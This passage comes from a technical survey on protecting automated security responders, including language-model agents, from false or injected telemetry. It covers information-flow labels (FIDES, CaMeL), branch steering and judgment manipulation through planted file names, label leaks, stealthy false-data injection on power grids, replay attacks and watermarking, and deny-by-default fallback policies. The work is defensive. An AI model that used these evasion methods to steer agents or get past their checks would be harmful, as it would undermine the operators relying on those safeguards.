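PECR lowers the rating of evidence once it is older than a target age, and the freshness part of the rating reaches zero at three times that age. If a source should report daily, an attacker who blocks it for three days makes its last report worthless. PECR then treats the missing value as unknown, not as safe. Suppose the missing value is whether outsiders can reach the vulnerable service, which can add up to 19.5 points to a score out of 100. If the other factors add up to 60, the true score lies between 60 and 79.5. Scores of 70 and above count as high priority, so PECR cannot determine whether the vulnerability is high priority and sends it to staff for verification, which gives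 the attacker more time.

Gaps in the evidence can create a lot of verification work. When Alam removed 10% of the values at random from a synthetic set of 100 vulnerabilities, PECR could no longer place 47 of the vulnerabilities. An attacker who chose which values to remove might need to remove fewer to have the same effect. Alam recommends guaranteeing a minimum place in the queue to items with low confidence and a high possible score. Blocking a source could also stall an automated responder, as delayed statements could in Salfeld-Nebgen's scheme.

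### Labels that follow data through an agent

Signatures and evidence ratings apply to data as it arrives. Once a language model has read the data, its output may mix sensor readings with file names that strangers wrote. Information-flow control deals with this by attaching a label to each value and carrying the labels along as the agent works. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a system of this kind from Microsoft, called FIDES. In its simplest form, each value is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and labels combine by these rules:

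T ⊔ T = T  T ⊔ U = U  U ⊔ U = U

Anything that depends on an untrusted value is therefore treated as untrusted. This is cautious, since a model's output may not depend on most of its input. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that tracking labels through a language model remains an open problem, so for now the output has to carry the labels of all the inputs.

Under FIDES's basic policy for consequential actions, both the decision to act and the details of the action must be trusted, so if the agent has read a customer's file name, it can no longer isolate FS-7. Biba's low-water-mark policy has the same drawback.

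FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted values in variables. The planner, the model that chooses the actions, receives a placeholder such as "file name 1" and can pass it to a tool without reading the value. A second, quarantined model can read the values and answer questions about them, but it cannot call tools, and its answers also go into variables. The rules can differ between parts of an action. For example, a message's recipient might have to be trusted, but not its text. A responder could then send a summary of the file names to the engineer on call, and the names could not redirect the message.

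CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a similar separation. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), one model writes a program from the user's request without reading untrusted data directly, and an interpreter runs the program and tracks the labels. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a FIDES planner can choose to read a hidden value and accept tighter restrictions afterwards, whereas CaMeL's planner cannot base its plan on results that arrive later.

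These methods work well against planted instructions. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and team messaging. None of the injections succeeded against FIDES with label checks, compared with 152 against an ordinary agent without them. These counts exclude attacks that only changed the wording of a result, such as by making a summary omit something. A misleading summary could be serious for a responder that reports to an engineer.

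The protection also made the agents less useful. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed between 41% and 59% of the tasks in each environment, compared with 70% to 99% for the unprotected agent. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, and it completed 32 of 48 runs without its policy checks and 18 of 48 with them. Many of the tasks require acting on untrusted data, which the checks are meant to prevent. A responder might lose even more, because most of its work is acting on telemetry.

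The labels also have to be right, and Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter could label untrusted values as trusted. For example, a program might set "isolate" to yes and change it to no if an untrusted file name contains the word "archive". If the name does not contain the word, the change never runs and CaMeL leaves "isolate" labelled as trusted, although the file name determined its value. An untrusted value could also count as trusted once it was inserted into a longer piece of text. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, and used the proof checker Lean to prove that its labels follow the flow of information.

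### False values in permitted fields

Even with perfect labels, an attacker can often influence which of the planned actions an agent takes. Suppose a responder plans to ask the quarantined model whether the renaming on FS-7 looks like ransomware, then isolate the server if the answer is yes and close the alert if it is no. The plan comes from a trusted request, and both actions are allowed. An attacker might still be able to change the answer to no by naming a file "approved nightly archive job". *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) acknowledges that it remains possible in a multi-agent version of CaMeL.

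A designer could forbid the responder from using the answer because it comes from untrusted text. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that takes this approach. It rejects a tool call if any argument is not trusted enough for that tool, and the quarantined model cannot raise the trust level of what it reads. In FIDES, a policy may accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer for a consequential action, on the grounds that a single bit is unlikely to carry an attack. A single bit is too little to hold an instruction, but it is enough to let an attacker who controls the answer decide whether FS-7 is isolated.

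*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) examines the same problem in agents that browse the web. The system hides untrusted parts of a page and lets the agent ask questions about them, with answers limited to types such as numbers, dates and yes or no. No planted instruction succeeded in the researchers' tests. But if an attacker could choose any answer of the permitted type, they could still mark a minor issue as critical or make the agent pick the wrong item from a list, which for a responder might be the wrong server. The researchers suggest asking about all the candidates in parallel and treating more than one match as a sign of tampering.

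*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) uses the term judgment manipulation for attacks in which data influences an agent's decision without being presented as a command. These attacks are hard to rule out because an agent often has to read the data to decide. Judgment manipulation caused the only two failures in 1,296 attacked runs of Garby and colleagues' own agent. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the contents with a different payment request. The agent's program had endorsed the file, meaning it had marked the contents as trusted for this purpose. Without endorsement, both the attack and the legitimate task fail. Garby and colleagues report that the same kind of attack succeeded against CaMeL, and that CaMeL's designers placed it outside their threat model. A responder would face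 the same difficulty if its operators told it to apply whatever fix a support ticket describes.

A person can make the endorsement instead. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, the user endorses an email that lists ten tasks, and the agent can then carry out all ten without asking for approval each time. On AgentDojo, their agent needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions than FIDES. But endorsement only helps against false data if the person can check the data against something other than the telemetry the agent read.

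Labels can also give false data more influence when an attacker controls a trusted source. A designer would probably label FS-7's signed sensor readings as trusted because they come from the company's equipment. The intruder's false report of 600 renames would then have a valid signature, a complete record and a trusted label, and the responder could isolate the server without reading any text labelled untrusted.

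## What comparing several sources can detect

If a false report passes all these checks, a responder may still detect it by comparing it with a source the intruder does not control. Most of what researchers know about such comparisons comes from control engineering, because power grids and factories have many sensors whose readings must be consistent with one another.

### Measuring disagreement

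A consistency check uses a model of the system to predict what each source should report. It raises an alarm if the gap between the predictions and the reports, called the residual, exceeds a threshold.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, describe the version that grid control centres use. Meters report power flows, and the control centre uses the readings to estimate the grid's state, such as the voltage angle at each junction. In the simplified linear model, the readings and the state are related by

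*z* = *Hx* + *e*

where *z* is the list of *m* readings, *x* is the list of *n* unknown state variables, and *e* is the meters' random error. The matrix *H* gives the readings that any state would produce and depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. The control centre finds the estimate *x̂* that best fits the readings. The residual is the size of the remaining mismatch, ‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

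Suppose three equally accurate meters measure the same flow and should each read 10. The flow is the only unknown, *H* is a column of three ones, and the best estimate is the average of the three readings.

| Readings | Estimate | Differences from the estimate | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 10, 10, 15 | 11.67 | −1.67, −1.67, 3.33 | 4.08 |
| 10, 15, 15 | 13.33 | −3.33, 1.67, 1.67 | 4.08 |
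| 15, 15, 15 | 15 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Real meters always disagree a little, so the threshold has to allow for random error. If each meter's error has a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 2.45 causes a false alarm in 5% of checks, or 72 a day if the control centre checks every minute. Raising the threshold to 3.72 cuts this to one or two a day, but it also lets an attacker distort the estimate more without setting off an alarm. Leaving random error aside, someone who controls one meter could raise its reading by about 4.5 instead of 3, and so shift the estimate by 1.5 instead of 1.

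An alarm doesn't show which source is wrong. When two of the three meters falsely read 15, the accurate meter is furthest from the estimate. Some early methods discarded the reading with the largest residual, which here would leave only the false ones. Liu and colleagues note that grid engineers knew about this problem and had developed better ways to identify groups of bad readings. But all of these methods relied on the same residual test to detect errors, and the last row of the table shows how an attacker can pass it.

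### False readings that fit together

The attack on all three meters is a case of a general result. Suppose an attacker wants to shift the estimate by *c* and adds the error *a* = *Hc* to the readings. These are exactly the changes that the meters would show if the state had really moved by *c*. The best estimate therefore moves from *x̂* to *x̂* + *c*, and the new mismatch is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

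The two *Hc* terms cancel, so the residual is the same as before. If the original readings would have passed the test, the false ones pass too, regardless of the size of *c* or the threshold. In the example, *c* is 5 and *a* is (5, 5, 5).

An attacker who controls only some of the meters needs a *c* for which *Hc* is zero at every other meter. Liu and colleagues prove that such a *c* always exists if the attacker controls at least *m* − *n* + 1 meters, because the remaining meters, at most *n* − 1, impose fewer conditions than the *n* unknowns. With three meters and one unknown, the attacker must control all three.

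In a simulated grid with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters, an attacker must control more than 820 meters to be guaranteed a way to insert an undetectable error. But an attacker who chooses the meters carefully needs far fewer, because a local change in the state affects only nearby meters. Liu and colleagues found that 10 compromised meters were enough in most cases to insert a chosen error into one state variable. At the weakest points of their test grids, 4 meters were enough to insert some undetectable error. An attacker who controlled a random 30% of the meters succeeded about 60% of the time in this grid and 10% of the time in one with 118 junctions.

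The attacker must also know *H* and alter the readings before the control centre uses them. Liu and colleagues call these requirements strong because power companies usually keep the configuration secret, but they note that commercial maps and satellite photos reveal some of it.

The algebra also shows that, to prevent a perfect attack, the defender has to protect enough meters that every possible shift in the state would change at least one protected reading. In the example, one protected meter is enough, because the attacker can no longer make all three agree on 15. The control centre also has to know which meter it protected, or it may discard that meter's reading.

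### Attacks that learn from past readings

Newer work has weakened the requirement that an attacker know the system. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, study the full nonlinear equations for alternating current and describe the residual as the distance between the readings and the nearest set of readings that the physics allows. A test of this distance can detect physically impossible readings but not false readings that are physically possible, however the attacker produced them.

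To show that an attacker can generate false readings that are consistent with each other without knowing the grid's parameters, Xiao and Weng trained a neural network on past measurements from six simulated grids with 14 to 200 junctions. The network included the general form of the power equations but not the properties of the lines. It learned to convert readings into an estimated state and back, so the attacker could shift the state and generate matching readings.

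The false readings were tested against the standard residual test and a detector trained to recognize normal readings. With thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate, more than 95% of the false readings passed both detectors, so they triggered no more alarms than genuine readings would. The trained detector missed more of them than the standard test did. False readings from two earlier generative methods, which did not include the physical equations, passed the standard test less often.

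These tests used simulated data, and the attacker had past readings from the whole grid and could alter any reading. An intruder with access to only a few meters would have fewer readings to learn from and alter. Still, *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a shift across several fields from attackers with full knowledge of a system to attackers who learn from data. A defence that depends mainly on keeping the model secret therefore looks weaker than it did in 2009.

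*Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) points out that an attack that evades one type of detector may be visible to another. For example, Xiao and Weng's attack shifted the readings noticeably while preserving their pattern over time, so a check for sudden jumps might detect its start. An attacker could respond by introducing the shift slowly.

### How many false sources a system can tolerate

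A system can also limit the damage by choosing a calculation that a minority of false sources cannot control. The number of sources it needs depends on the task:

| Task | Sources needed if *f* may be false | If one may be false |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that sources of the same value disagree | *f* + 1 | 2 |
| Find a value that the false sources cannot push outside the honest range | 2*f* + 1, using the median | 3 |
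| Recover the state of a changing system from different sensors | At least 2*f* + 1 | 3 or more |
| Get separate participants to agree through unsigned messages | 3*f* + 1 | 4 |

Disagreement is the easiest problem to detect, since one honest source is enough to contradict the others. But with only two sources, a responder can tell that one is wrong but not which one.

If three meters read 10, 10 and 15, the median is 10, while the average is 11.67. In general, the median of 2*f* + 1 readings has at least *f* + 1 readings at or below it and at least *f* + 1 at or above it. If at most *f* readings are false, each of these groups includes an honest reading, so the median stays within the range of the honest readings. If two of the three meters falsely read 15, the median is 15.

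The median works only when all the sources measure the same thing. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012), Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi consider sensors that measure different parts of a system whose state changes according to known rules. The attacker controls a fixed set of sensors and can make them report any values. They ask whether the readings from the other sensors, collected over time, determine the true state.

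A system can correct *q* false sensors only if any two possible states would eventually produce different readings on more than 2*q* sensors. Suppose states A and B produce different readings on only 2*q* sensors, and the true state is A. The attacker makes *q* of those sensors report what they would in state B. Half of those sensors now match A and half match B. Either explanation requires *q* false sensors, so no calculation can determine which state is the true one.

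An attacker who controls half the sensors can always prevent recovery. Fawzi and colleagues show that almost all systems of this mathematical form reach the best possible limit, such as two false sensors out of five. But a particular system can do much worse. If only two of five sensors respond to a certain fault, the system cannot correct even one false report about that fault. Calculating a given system's limit is hard, and so is finding the smallest set of false sensors that explains the data. Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster method that may correct fewer attacks.

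More participants are needed when they must all reach the same decision and some may tell different lies to different recipients. Computer scientists call this the Byzantine agreement problem. Suppose three responders must either all isolate FS-7 or all leave it connected. Responder 1 tells responder 2 to isolate it, but responder 3 claims that responder 1 said to wait. Responder 2 cannot tell whether responder 1 gave conflicting instructions or responder 3 misreported them. A fourth responder can also report what responder 1 said, which lets the honest responders decide by majority.

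Signatures remove this ambiguity because responder 3 could not forge a signed instruction from responder 1. The 3*f* + 1 limit also doesn't apply to one responder that reads several sensors and decides alone, so it isn't a reason to require four sensors. A fourth sensor may still help for other reasons.

### When several sources count as one

All these limits are based on the number of sources an attacker can falsify, which may be only loosely related to the number of devices the attacker breaks into. Fawzi and colleagues treat an attack on the link between a sensor and its reader as an attack on the sensor. If three of five sensors send their readings through the same relay, an intruder in the relay can falsify a majority of the readings without breaking into any sensor.

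Shared software also reduces the number of independent sources. Suppose a responder has five sources about FS-7: file renames, disk activity, processor load, a malware scanner and a report from the backup system. If one monitoring program on FS-7 supplies the first four, an intruder who controls that program can falsify all four. Against this intruder, the responder effectively has two sources. The responder can detect a disagreement between them but can't tell which is right, and a majority vote among the five would favor the intruder's false data.

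Sensors on separate machines can also share a weakness if they run the same program, since one faulty update or stolen administrator password may affect them all. Three copies of a language model that vote on the meaning of the same log share a weakness too. Voting may correct their random mistakes, but a false entry in the log reaches all three.

Extra sensors add little protection once a shared part is the main risk. If five sensors are each wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, three or more are wrong together about once in 100,000 readings. If they also share a feed that corrupts all five readings once in 1,000, a false majority becomes about 100 times more common, and adding 50 more sensors to that feed would not help. A designer should therefore list the programs, accounts, networks and suppliers behind each source, and count the sources that would remain uncompromised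 if an attacker controlled any one of these dependencies.

### Replayed readings and watermarks

An attacker can produce consistent readings without calculating them by recording the system while it is working normally and replaying the recording during an attack, as the Stuxnet malware did at an Iranian nuclear plant. Signed readings with fresh timestamps stop a replay on the network, but not one that an intruder feeds into the sensor before it signs the readings.

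Liu, Mo and Johansson explain in *Active Detection against Replay Attack* why a residual test may miss a replay. The recorded readings have the same statistical properties as genuine ones, and the controller uses them to update its predictions. In many systems, the predictions soon match the recording, and the test raises no more alarms than in normal operation. In others, the predictions and the recording diverge, and the test detects the attack.

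Mo and Sinopoli proposed a defence in 2009 and developed it with Chabukswar in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (2014). The controller adds a small random signal, called a watermark, to its commands and checks for its effect in the readings. For example, it might run a pump slightly faster or slower than needed, depending on a secret coin toss each minute, and look for matching changes in the flow. An old recording would show the effects of earlier tosses. If the flow meter were precise enough to reveal every toss, a recording would match 20 new tosses by chance about once in a million attempts.

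Real readings are noisy, so the controller has to look for a statistical match. A stronger watermark is easier to detect but disturbs the process more. Liu, Mo and Johansson show that the added control cost and the average rise in the detector's score during a replay are both proportional to the watermark's variance. Halving the size of the random changes therefore reduces both to a quarter.

Watermarks can also detect some false readings that are not replays. Satchidanandan and Kumar, in *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems*, assume a malicious sensor that can report anything but doesn't know the random signal that the actuator adds. They propose a test that detects such a sensor if it distorts its readings significantly.

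Rubio-Hernán and colleagues showed in *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* that Mo and Sinopoli's detector works against attackers who only eavesdrop, but fails against those who also infer how the system behaves. Without knowing the coin tosses, such an attacker could raise the pump's flow by 5 units and subtract 5 from each real reading. The readings would still contain the effect of the watermark, because the attacker removed only the effect of their own interference.

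*A Dynamic Coding Scheme to Prevent Covert Cyber-Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) classes covert attacks as "perfectly undetectable" in the sensor readings. The attacker needs detailed knowledge of the system and the ability to alter both commands and readings. Defenders can make this harder by transforming the signals in a way the attacker doesn't know. Liu, Mo and Johansson describe a design in which a filter alters each sensor's output and a matching filter at the receiver restores it. The filters do not disturb the process in normal operation, and they can help identify a replay attack.

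### Metrics, traces and logs

IT systems also record the same events in several ways. A metric counts requests or bytes, a trace follows one request through the programs that handle it, and a log describes individual events. Bilal and colleagues propose testing whether these three agree before an agent relies on them, but do not evaluate the test. Their warning about correlated sensors applies here too, since all three can agree and still be wrong if one program on the server produces them.

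On FS-7, the test could compare renames with disk activity. Ransomware usually rewrites the files it encrypts, so encrypting 600 files of 2 megabytes each should produce at least 1.2 gigabytes of disk writes. If the log shows 600 renames but the disk was almost idle, the responder has reason to doubt that ransomware caused them. The comparison can also reveal a suppressed alarm, because an intruder who deletes the rename records but cannot alter the disk metric leaves 1.2 gigabytes of writes unexplained.

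This comparison could expose a customer who renames harmless files to trigger the alert. But the customer could respond by rewriting the files too, and an overnight archiving job might also rename and rewrite files.

The predictions are looser than in a power grid, because no physical law fixes the relation between a log and a metric, and a software update can change it suddenly. Many systems also keep only a sample of their traces. If a system keeps 1% at random, the chance that real requests leave no trace at all is about 0.2% for 600 requests and 37% for 100, so a complete absence would be suspicious in the first case but weak evidence in the second. A threshold that ignores sampling would either raise constant false alarms or miss most forgeries.

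Telemetry injection can pass the test without any forgery. In Pasquini and colleagues' attack, the metrics, traces and logs all agree because the failed requests really happened. The planted diagnosis is false, but comparing counts and times does not check it.

Bilal and colleagues suggest a rule that addresses this more directly for tickets and runbooks. An agent may treat them as leads but must confirm them against independent operational evidence before proposing a change. If the same rule applied to logs, an agent that read planted text about a MySQL compatibility problem would have to find evidence of the problem somewhere the attacker cannot write, such as the database's own version check. Choosing that evidence is hard because a second log that copies the same web request would appear to confirm the diagnosis.

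Some designs compare interpretations of the same data instead of comparing sources. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warn that defences based on correlation can mistake manipulated telemetry for a real threat and disrupt their own network. Their system learns cause-and-effect relations from past telemetry and uses them to restrict which actions can follow which findings. One decision policy looks for threats, and a more conservative one challenges it. Their disagreement contributes to a score that can trigger human review. On a public dataset of traffic from connected devices, the system's false-positive rate was 1.8%, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three earlier methods. Comparing the policies may expose ambiguous evidence, but because both read the same telemetry, they are not independent sources,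 and a consistent set of false records could mislead both.

A responder could also apply the watermark idea by renaming a test file on FS-7 at random times and checking that the record arrives. A missing record would reveal a failed sensor, a blocked connection or a replay, even when no other source produces any records. An intruder who controls the sensor could still forward the test records and hide the rest, so the test files would have to look like ordinary ones.

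## Why refuse to act when a check fails

Suppose an alert reports that one account is renaming files on FS-7, but the signature on the sensor's records does not verify. Someone may have forged the records, or the ransomware may be real and an engineer may have given the sensor a new key and forgotten to register it. A responder that denies by default would leave FS-7 connected.

### From a failed check to lost authority

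The argument for refusing has four steps:

1. The company lets the responder isolate servers without asking because it has a safety argument, such as a proof that the gate blocks every forbidden action.
2. The safety argument assumes that the inputs are sound.
3. After a failed check, the company can no longer assume this about the inputs behind the proposed action.
4. The safety argument therefore does not cover the action, and the authority that depended on it lapses.

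The fourth step still needs an argument that inaction is the better default. Losing the evidence that an action is safe does not show that the action is unsafe, and doing nothing can also cause harm.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a system should refuse access unless it finds a condition that permits it. This is one of their eight design principles, "fail-safe defaults", which they credit to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. Their reason is that a faulty rule for granting access tends to shut out someone who should get in, which people quickly notice, while a faulty rule for excluding people tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed.

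For a responder that isolates servers, this is a reason to act rather than refuse. If it wrongly disconnects FS-7, staff lose access to their files and complain within minutes, but if it wrongly refuses to, the ransomware keeps running and perhaps nobody notices until morning. A designer can fix this by making every refusal raise its own alarm, and should do so for any responder that denies by default.

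Saltzer and Schroeder also require a system to check every access, which they say takes a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. They are sceptical of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. But they describe their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. On that view, a responder may sometimes act despite a failed check, if its designers can explain why.

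### What a refusal leaves in place

In access control, denying a request blocks a user, but denying a responder's action often lets traffic continue, because the action is itself a block. A component fails closed if it stops the service when it cannot decide, and fails open if it lets the service continue. A responder that refuses to isolate FS-7 fails closed in its use of its own authority, because it does not act, but fails open for the service, because FS-7 stays connected.

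| Proposed action | Result of refusing | Effect on the service |
|---|---|---|
| Let a user open a file | The user cannot open it | Fails closed |
| Isolate FS-7 | FS-7 stays connected, along with any ransomware on it | Fails open |
| Reconnect FS-7 after a clean-up | FS-7 stays offline | Fails closed |
| Stop a train | The train keeps moving | Fails open |

Most engineers would probably want a train to stop by default when an input check fails, because a moving train with unreliable inputs is usually more dangerous than a stationary one.

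When an action is temporary, refusing to act can let it lapse. Suppose the responder blocks a hostile address for an hour at a time and has to renew the block. If a failed check prevents the renewal, the attacker regains access, whereas a block that lasts until someone lifts it would stay in place. "Deny by default" does not determine which design to use, so a designer has to decide, for each action, what state the system should stay in when the responder refuses to act.

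### When refusing costs less than acting

A small model shows when refusal makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is genuine. Suppose that isolating a healthy server costs 100, that waiting during a real attack costs 10, and that correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of isolating is 100(1 − *p*) and the expected cost of waiting is 10*p*. Isolating is better when

100(1 − *p*) < 10*p*, or *p* > 100/110 ≈ 0.91

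If 95% of such alerts are genuine, isolating has an expected cost of 5 and waiting 9.5, so the responder should isolate FS-7.

Now suppose the alert fails a check that 2% of genuine alerts and 60% of forged ones fail. Out of 10,000 alerts, 9,500 are genuine and 500 are forged, so 190 genuine alerts and 300 forged ones fail. Only 190 of the 490 failing alerts are genuine, so *p* drops to 0.39. Isolating now has an expected loss of 61, compared with 3.9 for waiting, so the responder should refuse to isolate.

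The same evidence can justify a less harmful action. Suppose the responder could instead suspend the suspicious account, which would stop the attack equally well but cause a loss of only 1 if the alert were false. The threshold would then be 1/11, or about 0.09, and the responder should act even though the alert is probably forged.

| Cost of acting wrongly | Cost of waiting during a real attack | Threshold | Decision when *p* = 0.39 |
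|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.91 | Refuse |
| 5 | 10 | 0.33 | Act |
| 1 | 10 | 0.09 | Act |
| 100 | 200 | 0.33 | Act |

The case for refusal is therefore strongest when an action could do serious harm and is hard to reverse. A tested way of undoing the action weakens the case because it limits the harm from a mistake. The last row is an exception, even though the action could do serious harm. If the ransomware is about to reach the company's only backups, waiting may be so harmful that the responder should isolate the server despite the failed check.

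The decision also depends on how often genuine alerts fail the check. If a slow network makes 40% of genuine alerts arrive late, and 60% of forged alerts also arrive late, a late alert still has a 93% chance of being genuine, so the responder should isolate the server. Refusing to act after every failure suits checks that genuine data rarely fails, such as a signature check with well-managed keys.

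A company will rarely know these rates, and an attacker can change them, which favors a fixed rule. Under deny by default, the company does not need to estimate *p* during an incident. It only needs to decide beforehand which actions are too risky to take on doubtful evidence.

### Alternatives to doing nothing

A responder that is not allowed to isolate FS-7 can still look for better evidence. Suppose the backup system can report whether the files have become unreadable, and would confirm 90% of genuine alerts and 5% of forged ones. Of the 490 alerts that failed the check, it would confirm 171 genuine and 15 forged ones, so a confirmed alert would be genuine with probability 0.92, just enough to justify isolation. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend a similar arrangement, separation of privilege, in which different parties hold the two keys to a mechanism, so that no single deception is enough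 to unlock it. The 5% figure assumes that the forger does not control the backup system.

The responder can also ask a person, for example by having an engineer phone the account's owner. Suppose a real attack does 6 of its 10 units of damage during the call. If the call reveals whether the attack is real, the expected loss is 0.39 × 6, or 2.3, which is less than the 3.9 for simply waiting. Before the check failed, the expected loss would have been 5.7 for the call and 5 for isolating the server at once. In this example, human approval is worth the delay only because the check failed. The benefit disappears if nobody answers, or if the engineer only rereads the telemetry that failed the check.

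The responder could instead use the last known good state. This might mean relying on the last reading that passed its checks. If FS-7's standby fails about once in 1,000 hours of operation, a healthy reading from five minutes ago is out of date about one time in 12,000, and one from yesterday about 2% of the time. These figures cover only accidental failures. Using the last known good state might also mean restoring an earlier configuration, which carries the same risk as downgrading a package.

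### Falling back to advice

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, turn several of these options into a graded scheme for automated cyber defence. They borrow the operational design domain from the regulation of self-driving cars, where it means the conditions in which a car may drive itself. For a responder, the domain is a set of permitted combinations:

ODD ⊆ *A* × *T* × *D* × *P*

*A* stands for the kinds of equipment and accounts, *T* for the time windows, *D* for the levels of data sensitivity and *P* for the possible responses. A company might allow automatic isolation of test machines during normal working hours, but not of customer-facing servers during a migration.

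The responder is always in one of four control states:

| State | What the responder may do |
|---|---|
| Advisory | Propose actions for a person to approve |
| Reversible automated | Take actions that staff can undo within a set time |
| High-impact automated | Take serious actions that someone has authorised in advance, with a mandatory review afterwards |
| Halt | Almost nothing, until an operator restores its authority |

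In the example policy, when information about planned changes is missing or stale, the responder can no longer contain threats automatically and returns to the advisory state. It can still report to an engineer what it would have done.

Kang and colleagues work through two scenarios, one of which closely resembles the FS-7 example. A responder sees mass file renaming on an important server, isolates the server and freezes an account that other services use. The renaming was an approved migration, and the isolation interrupts a service for customers. They propose falling back to giving advice when information about changes is missing, requiring two independent signs of ransomware, and suspending automatic containment after repeated false alarms on the same kind of equipment. The second sign would need to be chosen carefully, since a migration can also cause heavy disk activity.

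In the other scenario, a server's clock drifts after maintenance and many employees' one-time login codes stop working. The responder treats the failed logins as an attack and locks out legitimate users across the organisation. Kang and colleagues would not let it impose such mass lockouts automatically. During maintenance or a clock fault, it would have to go back to giving advice or halt. Milder measures, such as limiting the rate of login attempts, would be available.

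The scheme can also widen a responder's authority. A responder may temporarily be allowed to isolate production servers, which the policy normally forbids, if it receives a severe ransomware indicator and a fresh attestation (recent cryptographic evidence about a system's state). This helps when waiting would be very damaging. But an intruder who controls the sensor might be able to supply both a false indicator and valid evidence, and so trigger a more powerful response than the policy normally allows.

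The scheme gives little weight to human approval unless it is likely to arrive in time. Kang and colleagues define an intervention probability, the chance that a qualified person can override the responder within a set time limit, and propose estimating it from records of how quickly staff respond. They also require staff to rehearse undoing each reversible action, and suspend the responder's authority if a rehearsal fails or takes too long. They evaluated the scheme only by applying it to the two scenarios on paper, so this doesn't show how often a working responder would fall back to giving advice or what the consequences would be.

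### Tampered, missing and partial evidence

Fernandez (2026), in *Reconstructive Authority Model*, distinguishes the integrity of evidence from its coverage. Attestation can show that nobody has tampered with the facts a gate receives, but not that those facts are enough to justify the action. The model (RAM) therefore tests the two separately and repeats both tests before each step, so an earlier approval never carries over.

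The gate considers the facts it can prove, the assumptions its designers have declared, and the remainder that it cannot observe. It then decides whether they support the requested action. Applied to isolating FS-7, the outcomes might be:

| Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The signature on the sensor's records fails | Halt at once, without assessing the action |
| The standby's status is missing | Halt for lack of information |
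| The standby reports that it is down | Definite refusal |
| The facts justify suspending the account but not isolating the server | Take the narrower action |
| All required facts are present and support isolation | Isolate FS-7 |

Separating these cases helps the people who receive the escalation. A failed signature might call for investigating the sensor, whereas a missing status might need only a second query. When information is missing, RAM halts or defers the action, which is stricter than SecODD's example policy of returning to advice.

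Fernandez argues that halting follows logically from incomplete observation. If some relevant facts are always hidden, two situations can look identical to the gate although the action is valid in only one of them. A gate that must never take an invalid action therefore has to halt in both. This is correct, but a gate that had to rule out every hidden danger would never act. RAM avoids this by requiring only the facts on a list that its designers choose. In the published code, the gate acts once four named conditions hold, whatever else may be true. Its guarantee against invalid actions therefore depends on how well the list covers the facts that decide whether an action is valid, and the simulation that supports the guarantee uses a list matched to those facts.

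The argument also treats halting as the safe outcome. Fernandez measures how often the gate halts needlessly, but does not weigh the damage an attack may do while the gate is halted. If a required fact is permanently unavailable, RAM halts indefinitely. Fernandez calls this "a feature, not a bug" because it exposes missing instrumentation, and recommends that operators add the instrumentation or relax the requirement instead of overriding the halt. For FS-7, such a halt could leave an infected server connected until the fact becomes available or a person intervenes.

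Fernandez leaves attackers who feed the gate false observations, such as signed readings from a compromised sensor, to future work.

### What official guidance asks for

Governments have published advice on these questions, but none of it is binding on companies in general. The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with other US agencies and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It tells developers to abort a training run if the database's certificate fails its check, and to discard downloaded data that does not match its recorded hash. Both instructions concern training data. Judging by the decision model, the rule to refuse is easier to follow there because stopping a training run usually wastes some time and money, whereas stopping a responder may let an attack continue.

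Stopping can be more dangerous in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as generators and water pumps. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, calls for AI systems to "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations". Operators should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and should set thresholds for doing so. They should also define a known good state and keep a person involved when AI actively controls equipment. The document suggests checking an AI system's output against alternative sensors, including the operators' own senses.

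Manual control is a useful fallback only if staff still know how to use it. The same guidance warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode the skills needed to run a plant during a failure, and recommends training to maintain them.

The closest official statement of deny by default for agents is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They recommend fail-safe settings that require agents "to stop and escalate issues to human reviewers in uncertain scenarios". In an appendix, they also recommend checking the integrity and freshness of messages before use. If a failed check counts as an uncertain scenario, an agent that follows both recommendations would refuse to act and escalate the issue to a human reviewer.

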